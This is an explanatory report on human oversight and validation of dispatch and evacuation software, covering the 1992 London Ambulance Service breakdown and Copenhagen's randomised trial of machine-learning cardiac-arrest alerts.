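# Human oversight and prospective validation of automated emergency dispatch and evacuation routing

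## How emergency calls and evacuations are handled, and where software enters

Emergency dispatch means answering calls for help, judging how urgent each one is, and sending an ambulance, fire engine or police car. Evacuation means moving people out of an area threatened by fire, flood or storm, and evacuation routing means choosing the roads they take. In both, people make quick decisions about others they cannot see, using incomplete information.

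Dispatch centers have used software for decades, mainly to track vehicles and suggest which one to send. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples. They transcribe calls, raise alerts during the call, or rank waiting patients. In evacuations, computer models forecast where a fire will spread and how long the roads will take to empty. The harm a wrong output can do depends on the step at which it appears and who can still correct it.

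### From the call to the ambulance

A call to an emergency number (911 in the United States, 112 across the European Union) reaches a call-taker, who questions the caller. A dispatcher decides which unit goes where. In some centres one person does both jobs.

The call-taker needs to know where the patient is, what has happened, and whether the patient is awake and breathing. Many centres use a protocol, a fixed set of questions with rules that turn the answers into a level of urgency. Software mostly transcribes and flags at this point, while the call-taker still decides what to ask next and what to believe. NTIA's *improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence*, a page from the US agency that advises the government on telecommunications, describes systems that convert speech to text, translate it and pick out urgent keywords. Some tools also cover the protocol. APCO International's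 *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, a page from an American association of emergency communications staff, announces a June 2026 partnership to bring the association's protocols into a GovWorx product. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

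The next step is to set the priority level, which determines how fast help leaves and who waits. People find this hard even without software. *Emergency medical dispatching* (Torlén Wennlund, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, compared two Swedish protocols in a simulation with 1,293 calls, using expert consensus as the correct answer. The Swedish Index led to the correct priority in 54% of calls and RETTS-A in 48%. The Swedish Index produced more overtriage (too high a priority), at 37.9% of calls against 28.6% for RETTS-A, but less undertriage (too low a priority), at 6.3% against 23.4%. Choosing a protocol therefore involves a tradeoff between wasted ambulances and patients who wait too long, and so does choosing software that sets or suggests priorities.

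The thesis also covers 571,163 real missions in the Stockholm region between August 2019 and September 2022. In 16.3% of them, the patient needed a time-critical intervention before reaching hospital. Dispatchers had given 81.2% of these patients the top priority, 18.2% the second, and 504 people, about one in 200, the lowest. The patients whom dispatchers ranked too low often had unspecific symptoms, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in what callers can report, and this also limits any program that works from the same conversation.

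The dispatcher then chooses a unit using computer-aided dispatch, software that tracks open calls and the status of every vehicle. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), an audit for the city of Seattle, describes the system the fire department has used since 2003, which recommends units based on the reported problem and the location. When several patients are waiting for one free ambulance, software can also rank them, as in the system tested in Uppsala and Västmanland. The crew then usually chooses the route using a navigation device and its own knowledge of the streets.

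In all of these steps software transcribes, flags, ranks or recommends, and a person does the rest. For non-emergency calls, however, software has begun to act. Many American centres are short of staff and receive large numbers of these calls, and some now have AI handle them, as WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reported in August. The same month, Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) described plans for a phased introduction at Westcomm Regional Dispatch. The risk is probably mostly low, but a person or a program still has to decide that a call is not an emergency, which is a priority decision. Trained dispatchers in Stockholm sometimes missed patients with vague symptoms, and such patients may also ring the non-emergency line.

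### How many centres use AI

The most recent figures come from a survey of 740 American emergency communications professionals, published in early December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) named the researchers as APCO International and RapidSOS, a company that sells data and software to emergency centres. The two articles appear to describe the same survey, since they list the same three priority uses. Their figures presumably differ because "exploring" is a wider category than "evaluating".

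Both numbers include centres that are only considering AI, so neither shows how many use it daily. The 740 respondents are individuals, and several may work at the same centre. How well they represent the country's centres depends on how the two organisations found them. A sample drawn from an association's members or a company's customers would probably over-represent people interested in AI. RapidSOS also has a commercial stake in the answers. Its *First Response, FUTURE TECH* promotes AI for transcription, translation and non-emergency tasks, the same uses that respondents put first.

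A 2025 survey by another professional association and the software company Carbyne, described in NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), gives some detail behind such totals. It found that 42% of centres did not yet use AI but were interested in it. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that among those that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. But demand already extends to the priority decision, since 49% of respondents said automated triage would ease their workload, compared with 41% for transcription.

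### From the first report to empty roads

An evacuation involves more organisations than an ambulance call, and no single person is central to it. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance* sets out the sequence for fires: detect the fire and project its spread, decide who should leave and when, notify them, and get them out by road. The guidance describes best practice but is not mandatory, so local arrangements differ.

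Fire officers begin by forecasting the fire's spread with simulation software, which combines the fire's position with weather, terrain and vegetation to estimate where it will be in the coming hours. Ideally, planners have already divided the district into evacuation zones with boundaries that residents can recognise. Officials can then warn a whole zone or order it to evacuate. Planners also set decision points for each zone, which are criteria agreed in advance for issuing a warning or an order, such as the fire crossing a certain ridge.

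The placing of a decision point is a matter of arithmetic. Clearance time is the time from an evacuation order until the last vehicle has left the danger area, and evacuation models estimate it from population, road capacity and bottlenecks. The order has to go out while

time until the fire reaches the exit road > time to decide and send the alert + clearance time + margin for error.

Suppose a forecast gives three hours before the hazard arrives, a model estimates a clearance time of two hours, and approving and sending the alert takes 20 minutes. That leaves a margin of 40 minutes, which one stalled truck or a change of wind can use up. When the minimum evacuation time is two hours, FEMA advises planners to allow more, because of bottlenecks and unforeseen trouble. Software produces both the forecast and the clearance time, so an official who accepts them has little left to decide, even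 though the order is issued in the official's name.

Fire departments often recommend an evacuation, but local law determines who may order one, and under the guidance agencies should specify this in their plans. A warning tells residents that an order may follow, so people with disabilities or livestock have reason to leave early. An order tells everyone to leave at once. Officials can send either through the national alerting system, which reaches mobile phones, radio, television and weather radio. In this system, the software transmits messages that a person has written and approved. FEMA lists slow approval, alerting system failures and badly written messages among the causes of evacuation delays.

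Households then decide whether to leave, and some leave, some wait, and others ignore the message because they have had too many. Police and traffic staff close junctions, adjust signals or turn inbound lanes outbound (contraflow). Cameras and traffic data can show them where queues are forming. Plans name the exit routes, but fallen trees, power lines, locked gates and abandoned cars can block any of them. The guidance therefore asks for alternatives, including refuge areas such as large car parks where people can survive if no road is open. In a "no-notice" fire, the flames reach the exit roads before people can get out, and most of this sequence happens within a few minutes.

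### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act before the software's recommendation takes effect, as when a dispatcher has to confirm the suggested ambulance. A human is on the loop when the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Regardless of the centre's policy, an automated service for non-emergency calls has a human on the loop only if a call-taker actually follows the conversations and can take one over.

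Suppose a dispatch program sends the suggested unit unless the dispatcher objects within ten seconds. The screen may look the same as one with a confirm button, but the dispatcher is now on the loop rather than in it. If the suggestion is wrong, a distracted dispatcher will let the wrong ambulance go, whereas with a confirm button the distraction would only delay the dispatch.

An override is a person's decision to act against the system's recommendation or to stop its action. To be able to do this in practice, the person needs four things.

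- Time. A call-taker who is giving instructions for chest compressions cannot also study an alert and its reasons. An official with a 40-minute margin cannot commission a second fire forecast.
- Independent information. The call-taker hears the caller's voice and can ask another question. A dispatcher in the next room who sees only a priority code and an automatic summary has nothing to check the code against except the summary, and both may contain the same mistake. The 13 dispatchers whom Torlén Wennlund interviewed spoke of gathering information creatively and reassessing it throughout the call, work that a summary leaves out.
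- Authority. The person must be allowed to depart from the recommendation and must not expect punishment for a reasonable departure that turns out badly. If every override needs a written justification and acceptance needs none, staff will learn which is safer for them.
- A usable alternative. Rejecting a suggested ambulance helps only if the dispatcher can find another, which requires an up-to-date picture of the fleet that does not depend on the rejected software. Rejecting an evacuation route requires a second road.

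These conditions do not make up for one another. A dispatcher with full authority and no time will accept nearly everything.

### Errors in following and in ignoring advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It produces two kinds of mistakes. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a dispatcher downgrades a call because the software ranked it low, even though the caller described chest pain. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a call-taker hears gasping that suggests a cardiac arrest but carries on with routine questions because no alert appeared.

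The opposite failure, underuse, is ignoring machine advice that is correct. Training staff to avoid one failure can easily increase the other. The number of overrides is not very informative by itself, because a centre where staff accept 98% of recommendations may have excellent software or inattentive staff. Telling these apart requires knowing which recommendations were right.

### Measuring accuracy

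Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies of a given kind that a system or person detects. Specificity is the share of other calls that the system or person leaves unflagged. Improving one usually worsens the other, because a lower threshold for flagging a call catches more emergencies but also flags more of the other calls.

In records of 25,025 calls from four Swedish regions in 2015, Torlén Wennlund compared dispatchers working alone with dispatchers supported by a registered nurse, using the ambulance crew's later assessment as the standard. For the most urgent priority, dispatchers alone had a sensitivity of 54.6% and a specificity of 67.3%, compared with 29.6% and 84.8% for dispatchers with a nurse. Dispatchers also agreed with the crew on priority less often with a nurse (41.5%) than alone (50.7%). This is weak evidence that nurses make dispatch worse, because only about 1,160 of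 the assessed calls involved one, and dispatchers may have asked for help with the hardest calls. But the result does not support the common assumption that involving a second person improves a decision.

Staff who receive alerts care most about a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It depends on how common the emergency is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

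Suppose a hypothetical system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and is used in a centre where 1,000 of 100,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest. It flags 900 of the arrests and 5% of the other 99,000 calls, which is 4,950 false alerts, so only 15% of its alerts are right. Raising specificity to 99% cuts the false alerts to 990 and increases the share of correct alerts to 48%. A system with high sensitivity and specificity can therefore still be wrong in most of its alerts. Call-takers who see many false alerts have some reason to stop responding to the system, which is one way it can become underused.

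### Testing on past records and in live use

Retrospective testing measures a system's performance on records of past events. Prospective validation measures it on events as they occur, under a plan fixed beforehand so that nobody can choose the measure of success after seeing the results. Silent trials and randomised trials are forms of prospective validation.

| Test | How it works | What it can and cannot show |
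|---|---|---|
| Retrospective testing | Researchers run the system on old calls or past fires | It can show how well the system sorts known cases, but not how it copes with live conditions or what staff do with its output. |
| Prospective validation | Researchers follow a fixed plan and measure the system on new events | It can show whether accuracy holds up on current events, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the system improved anything. |
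| Silent trial | The system runs on live events while staff do not see its output | It can show live accuracy without influencing any decision, but not whether staff would follow, ignore or misread the output. |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which events staff handle with the system's help | It can show whether the system changes decisions or outcomes in that service, but not whether the effect will last or carry over to another. |

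Another weakness of old records is that earlier decisions shaped them. If a caller was refused an ambulance, no crew examined the patient, and the record may not show whether the refusal was right. In that case, testing a system on the record can't reveal whether it would be wrong to refuse the same caller.

A system that performs well in a live trial can become less accurate as callers, records or working practices change. This loss of accuracy is called drift, and a new protocol, a new telephone system or an epidemic can cause it. A good trial result is therefore evidence about the period in which the trial ran.

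Medical dispatch suits these methods well. A large centre takes thousands of calls a week, the software's help can be randomly assigned to some of them, and hospital records often show within days which patients were really ill. Evacuations are harder to study because a given town may evacuate only once in a generation. Nobody would randomly choose which streets receive an order, and if the residents get out in time, it remains uncertain whether a different order would have served them better. A fire or traffic model can run silently during a real evacuation, but each fire adds only one case. Evidence on evacuation software therefore relies on simulations and reconstructions of past disasters, and is much weaker than the evidence on ambulance dispatch.

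## London, 1992: ambulance allocation handed to software

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began letting software choose the ambulance for most emergency calls. The attempt lasted about a day and a half. The software used no machine learning and proposed the nearest vehicle that its records showed as free. Those records were often wrong, and that same morning the service removed the means staff had been using to correct them.

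The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). It was written by the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. The authority that commissioned the report also oversaw the London service, and in 1995 a parliamentary committee complained that the authority had an interest in a report that passed over its own failings. McGrath (2003) records the complaint in *Organisational Culture and Information Systems Implementation*, a doctoral thesis that draws on conversations with more than 150 of the service's staff. The complaint is a reason for caution about how the inquiry assigned blame, but it matters less for the account of how the software behaved, which the staff's accounts largely support.

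### From paper slips to automatic proposals

The service covered about 600 square miles and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Under the paper system, a call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end checked for duplicates and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions of London. The allocator kept an "activation box" with a form for each vehicle, noted vehicles' positions and status as the radio operator relayed them, and decided which ambulance to send. The process could take up to three minutes.

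Managers wanted the call-taker to handle a simple case alone, perhaps in under a minute. The software would propose an ambulance, and the call-taker could accept the proposal and send it if the ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient. A human allocator would handle only the remaining calls. This nominally kept a human in the loop, but the map on the call-taker's screen drew on the same data as the proposal, so it offered no independent check. The design also left little room for disagreement, as the inquiry observed that regular attempts to second-guess the software would make it work worse.

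### How wrong data produced wrong allocations

The software needed the current position and status of every ambulance. A radio-location device supplied the position, and the crew reported the status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle when they set off, arrived, left for hospital and became free.

The system's information about ambulances could be wrong without anyone being careless. Crews at a difficult scene sometimes forgot to press a button, or pressed it in a radio blackspot. At shift changes, so many crews logged on at once that the radio channels became congested. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to, and until October 1992 an error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Staff told McGrath of an ambulance that appeared on screen as the nearest one available while it was in the headquarters workshop, and of another that the map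 showed in a reservoir for three weeks.

Managers blamed much of this on sabotage. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse and treated such misuse as one of many causes. But some of McGrath's interviewees described crews sending false information and pushing screwdrivers into aerials.

Suppose an ambulance is free and three minutes from a patient, but the crew's last button press never reached the control room. The software still lists the vehicle as busy and proposes another, nine minutes away. Nine minutes is within the limit, so the call-taker accepts without an allocator reviewing the decision. The second ambulance has left its own area, so the next patient there gets one from even further away.

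For most of 1992, staff caught many such errors. The service had introduced the software in stages since January, and calls were still printed. Each division had an allocator who worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, kept the activation box and could override the software's proposals. Interviewees told McGrath that running the two systems side by side doubled the workload, and that they had to radio crews to ask which call each crew was on. These conversations also allowed staff to correct wrong records.

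### 26 and 27 October: the overload

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service changed almost everything about this arrangement at once. It rearranged the control room, began treating London as a single area instead of three, and dropped the paper and the activation boxes. One interviewee recalled the chief executive walking off with one of the boxes. The service also separated allocators from radio operators and told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed.

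While calls were few, staff coped. As they increased, the problems began to feed one another, in a sequence that the inquiry reconstructed:

1. More wrong positions and statuses entered the records, and allocators in their new places noticed fewer of them.
2. The software sent two ambulances to one patient, or sent a distant one when a closer one was free. This left fewer vehicles for the next call, and the program took longer to calculate a proposal when the candidates were further away.
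3. When a vehicle's button presses did not follow the expected order, the software produced an exception message for staff to resolve. It also put calls that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. Unresolved messages generated further messages, the growing lists slowed the computers, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen.
4. Patients waited, and callers rang again to ask where the ambulance was. The software did not recognise every duplicate, and there were too few call-takers. Average ringing times reached about ten minutes.
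5. Crews arrived late, met angry members of the public and grew frustrated themselves. This probably led to more missed buttons and more swapped vehicles, which put more wrong data into the records.

In one morning, staff lost the time, independent information, authority and usable alternative they needed to correct the software's allocations. They could still change a vehicle's status by hand or work through the exception messages, but only while they could keep up. They had no paper record to compare with the screen. The service had also ordered them to keep voice contact with crews to a minimum, so more instructions reached the ambulances as data, while wrong and duplicate allocations went uncorrected. At one point staff cleared the whole queue of exception messages to speed up the computers, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. While an allocator had a vehicle selected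 on screen, nobody else could assign it, so a hesitant allocator kept ambulances out of use.

Two days after the switch, the health secretary told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown, according to Hansard (1992). Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported an influx of 600 calls above the usual 2,300. The inquiry disagreed that London had been unusually busy, because ambulances carried fewer emergency patients on both days than the October average and, after allowing for surplus repeat calls, call volume was only 6% above average. The breakdown itself had caused most of the extra calls. A load test with an ordinary busy day's calls would therefore have missed the problem unless the testers had also fed in lost messages and wrong positions, which the inquiry thought they could have done.

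On the afternoon of 27 October, the control room went back to printing slips and having staff choose which vehicle to send, but kept the computerised call-taking. This worked reasonably well for a week. Much of the software was the same, which suggests that how people worked with it mattered a great deal, although the service had also put more call-takers on each shift.

### 4 November: the software fault

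The second failure had a different cause. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computers slowed down and then locked up because the central server had run out of memory. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in a piece of code that took up a little memory each time the system mobilised an ambulance and never released it.

A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had designed the automatic changeover for the paperless system and had never set it up for the version with printers, which everyone had regarded as temporary. The inquiry doubted that conventional testing would have caught the memory fault, but a trial of the changeover would have shown that the backup was missing.

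Staff restarted their machines, but this did not work. They then listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had accounted for every call, and switched to paper, radio and telephone. There was little disruption, partly because few people were calling at that hour. Patients had waited far longer in October, when the computers had done broadly what their designers intended.

### What the service had tested

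The service knew what a load test was for. It had abandoned an earlier dispatch system in 1990 because tests showed that it would not cope. The inquiry's findings on its successor come down to this:

| Area | Done before 26 October | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Tests of separate parts, and nine months of partial live use | A test of the complete system, or repair of the last 81 of 1,513 reported problems |
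| Load | An inconclusive attempt in January, on unfinished software | A full-load test of the finished system and its radio channels |
| Backup | Provision of a second server | A test of whether it would take over |
| Staff training | Separate courses for control room staff and crews, much of it long before the switch | Complete and consistent training, with some of it shared by both groups |
| Phased introduction | Call-taking, vehicle tracking and data messages, brought in by division | A trial of working across all London without paper |

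Two of the 81 open problems were in a category that the service itself defined as severe enough to stop the system working in live use. Nine months of partial use had also given plenty of warning about how often the data were wrong, and had shown that the service could function when allocators corrected them. The service then adopted the software without those corrections, although partial use could not show how it would perform that way.

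Managers went ahead because they were under heavy pressure to improve response times and believed the software would do it. In August 1991 they signed a software contract for full operation by January 1992, although consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made package. When suppliers objected to the timetable, the service told them it was not negotiable. In March 1992, the service's systems manager warned that the communications still needed volume testing, but the board never received the report. The chief executive assured the regional authority that there was no evidence the software would be unreliable, but the inquiry pointed out that nobody had gathered evidence that it would be reliable. Dalcher (1999), in *Disaster in London*, also says that the organisation's culture and the financial climate played a major part in the failure.

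### The claims about deaths

Press reports soon linked the breakdown to as many as 20 deaths, and NUPE, a union representing ambulance staff, said the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry replied that only a coroner's court could determine whether a delay had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases involving the ambulance service since November 1991, and the inquiry was told that they had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. The inquiry asked the media to make this clear.

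Later accounts still repeated the number. *Safety failure*, a page on the University of Cambridge computer science department's website, says about 20 people are believed to have died, and Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) mentions reports of up to 30. McGrath's thesis states 20 deaths as fact. But in *The Golden Circle*, an article on the service's recovery, McGrath calls the 20 deaths an allegation and refers readers to the inquiry's reply.

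None of these accounts offers evidence for a figure of 20 or 30. The coroners' cases do not show that the delays were harmless either, because they go back almost a year before the switch, coroners look into only some deaths, and nobody in these accounts compared patients' outcomes on those two days with those on other days. It is well established that many people waited much too long. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes ambulances that took several hours to arrive.

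### Recommendations, and the systems that followed

The inquiry did not want London to stay with paper. It considered the idea behind the software sound and recommended a new system, with fully tested backup and enough time for consultation, testing and training. It expected the work to take up to four years and proposed an order for it:

- First, computerised call-taking, with printed slips for the allocators and safeguards to ensure that every call was printed and acted on. During the partial trial, a printer that someone had switched off had already cost one patient an ambulance.
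- Then, reliable information on vehicle positions and status, which human allocators would use to make their own choices.
- Last, automatic proposals, at first only as suggestions to allocators. Call-takers could send ambulances on the strength of a proposal only when there was "total confidence" in the proposals, and only within limits such as ten minutes' travel.

The inquiry wanted automation to assist the allocators, not replace them, until location and status data were virtually 100% accurate. This order leaves the riskiest step, replacing the allocators, until last. However, the inquiry did not define "total confidence" in measurable terms. It set no acceptable rate of wrong proposals and no length of trial, so the decision to move on would again depend on managers' judgement.

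Dispatching on paper was also unsafe. In June 1994, while the control room was still working by hand, an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications of a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second inquiry criticised the management, the distribution of staff and the lack of modern technology.

The next system, introduced in January and February 1996, covered only call-taking. McGrath describes how the service built it in-house with a group of control room staff that deliberately included sceptics. The staff were able to delay the launch from December to January because they did not want to use an unfamiliar system on New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year. Ambulances reached 36% of emergencies within eight minutes in the last quarter of 1996, up from an average of 16% in 1995. Software alone does not explain the improvement, because the service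 had also changed its shift rosters, moved crews between stations and had some of them wait for calls in their vehicles. At the end of 2001, staff were still allocating ambulances largely by hand.

When the dispatch computers failed again in 2009, staff wrote calls on paper and passed them to crews by radio. The service told Digital Health that it had lost no calls. A replacement called CommandPoint caused so many problems at its first launch in June 2011 that the control room went back to paper until technicians switched the old system back on. According to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012), the service then ran three tests with real emergency calls before it switched over fully, at 3 a.m. on 28 March 2012.

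## Copenhagen: alerts for cardiac arrest during live calls

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested a program that followed emergency calls live and alerted the dispatcher when the conversation suggested a cardiac arrest. The program had a much smaller role than the software that chose vehicles for London's ambulance service, and it was tested far more thoroughly. London's service did not know how often its software chose well. In tests on recorded and live calls, Copenhagen's program identified more arrests than the dispatchers did. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests, or recognise them any sooner, than dispatchers who did not see them.

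In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient loses consciousness and stops breathing normally. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can guide the caller through chest compressions (CPR) while the ambulance is on its way. In Copenhagen the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who question the caller themselves, so the alert reaches the person who can act on it.

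Cardiac arrests are hard to recognise during calls, partly because they are rare. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment of the software in which two of the service's researchers took part, reports that arrests make up about 1% of calls and that each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year. Some patients also gasp for a while after the heart has stopped, and callers can mistake this for normal breathing. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*, which used calls from 2016 onwards, found that dispatchers recognised 71% of arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. The gap suggests that Copenhagen could have improved its recognition rate a lot, though not necessarily through software.

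### How the software processed a call

In 2016, the service began working with Corti, a Danish company whose software Seattle's fire department later used. The service had just reviewed 1,300 calls about cardiac arrests to learn what the unrecognised arrests had in common, according to its slides, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017).

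In Corti's program, a speech recognition model transcribed the call, and a second model estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest from the transcript. During a live call, the program updated the estimate every second, using everything said so far, and raised an alert once the estimate passed a fixed threshold. For example, the estimate rose if the caller confirmed that the patient was unconscious, and if the caller then mentioned blue lips, it could rise enough to trigger the alert.

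An earlier version also used background noise, since gasping is a strong sign of an arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs sounded similar and caused many false alerts, so the developers restricted the program to words. This made it dependent on language, and its speech model worked only in Danish, while some dispatchers could also handle calls in English or German. The program showed no reasons for its alerts and never displayed a verdict of "no cardiac arrest".

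### The test on calls from 2014

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the program on recordings of 108,607 calls that the service had received in 2014. Of these, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest included in the study. The researchers excluded arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew and those in which someone had started CPR before calling, because the dispatcher had nothing left to recognise. The program trained on calls from the same year, but the researchers rotated the data so that the program never classified a call on which it had trained.

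The program flagged 772 of the 918 arrests, a sensitivity of 84.1%. The dispatchers had recognised 665 at the time, or about 72.5%. The program's specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3% against 98.8% for the dispatchers. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the program and 54 for the dispatchers, though in a few calls the program was minutes ahead.

The program and the dispatchers recognised mostly the same arrests. Both recognised 655, the program flagged another 117 that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers recognised 10 that the program missed. Dispatchers working without alerts had therefore recognised 85% of the arrests that the program flagged, which mattered for the trial.

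Dispatchers did better when the caller was beside the patient and when they asked about consciousness and breathing. They did worse when a bystander had seen the collapse, possibly because such patients are more often still gasping during the call. Blomberg and colleagues thought the program could prompt dispatchers to ask more about breathing and consciousness but should not send ambulances by itself. They also called for a randomised trial.

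### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran from 1 September 2018 to 31 December 2019. The trial used the same program as the earlier study, without retraining. Whenever the program flagged a suspected arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. In the control group, the program recorded the time of the alert without showing it to the dispatcher, so those calls amounted to a silent trial.

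The alert was a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen. The trial's registry entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark), gives the text as "Suspect cardiac arrest". Dispatchers helped design the alert in workshops. They could ignore it, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Zicari and colleagues say dispatchers were instructed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The two accounts are consistent if dispatchers were meant to use the answers to decide whether to follow the alert.

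The lead researcher held four one-hour training sessions for the staff. In the pilot month that followed, every alert appeared on screen so that most dispatchers would see one before the trial began. During the trial, a dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the program had detected no sign of cardiac arrest or had withheld an alert. The reviewers who later used the recordings to time the dispatcher's recognition of cardiac arrest did not know which group a call belonged to.

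The program flagged 5,847 calls, and 5,242 of them entered the trial. The researchers removed 4,588 of these, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with the alert shown and 336 with it hidden.

| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
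| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In both groups, callers received CPR instructions much less often than dispatchers recognised an arrest. Only about 69% of callers received instructions when the arrest was recognised, so some obstacles to early CPR arise after the point where an alert can help.

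### Accuracy in live use

The benefit did not appear, but the program's accuracy barely declined. Blomberg and colleagues measured it on all 169,049 calls the program processed during the trial, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests.

| Measure | Program, 2014 recordings | Program, live calls | Dispatchers, 2014 | Dispatchers, trial period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
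| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 17.8% | 33.0% | 55.8% |

This is a good result, given that the calls were at least three and a half years newer than those used to train the program. The live task was also harder than the one in the earlier study, because the program had to classify each call during the conversation rather than at the end of the recording. It probably helped that the calls came to the same centre in the same language, and that the dispatchers had similar training. The result does not show whether the program would do as well in another city.

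### How often an alert was right

As in the hypothetical centre with 1,000 arrests among 100,000 calls, most alerts were false despite this accuracy:

true alerts: 1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 944

false alerts: (169,049 − 1,110) × (1 − 0.974) ≈ 4,370

share of alerts that are right: 944 / (944 + 4,370) ≈ 17.8%, or roughly one in six.

An alert was still informative, since only about 0.7% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest and an alert raised that probability roughly 27-fold.

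Many of the false alerts also concerned people who were seriously ill or already dead. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the program's mistakes during the trial period. In 28% of the false alerts the caller had described the patient as unconscious, and in 13% the patient was dead, with signs that made resuscitation pointless. Dispatchers gave about two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls a full cardiac arrest response anyway.

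### What following every alert would have meant

The trial paper estimates what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that did not. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. If callers had received CPR instructions as often as in the other recognised arrests, about 37 of the 54 patients would have had a chance of earlier CPR. The number who would have survived is unknown but probably small, since fewer than one in ten people generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The extra 2.7% may still be reasonable for a service with ambulances to spare. In a service where patients already wait,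 some of those 1,519 journeys would delay help for someone else, and the trial did not measure such delays. The 2.7% also does not show how much extra work would fall on the physician-staffed vehicles, which are presumably scarcer.

Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring dispatchers to follow the alerts, on the grounds that letting them ignore alerts can be expected to lead to deaths. But such a rule would overrule dispatchers only when they have heard the conversation and disagree with the alert, and the program is much less reliable in those calls than it is on average.

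### What a dispatcher should do with an alert

Suppose acting on a correct alert brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one has a cost C. If p is the chance that the alert is right, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

With p at 17.8%, the benefit must be at least 4.6 times the harm. Sending an ambulance to a possible cardiac arrest seems to meet that condition easily.

The one-in-six figure, however, includes calls in which the dispatcher already suspects an arrest and the alert changes nothing. A dispatcher who doubts an alert needs to know how often alerts are right when dispatchers disagree with them. Among flagged calls in the trial, dispatchers missed 54 real arrests, while 1,519 false alerts had received less than a full ambulance response. These figures suggest that a disputed alert is right about once in 29 times, so acting on it is justified only if the benefit when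 it is right is at least 28 times the harm when it is wrong. This estimate is crude because the first figure is based on missed diagnoses and the second on ambulance responses, but the chance is clearly much lower than one in six.

The sensible response to such an alert is therefore to ask again whether the patient is awake and how the patient is breathing, rather than obey or dismiss it. This takes a few seconds, and the answers are better evidence than the alert. They need to be specific, because a caller may say "yes, he's breathing" about a patient who is gasping. If the dispatcher has just asked and received clear answers, ignoring the alert may be reasonable.

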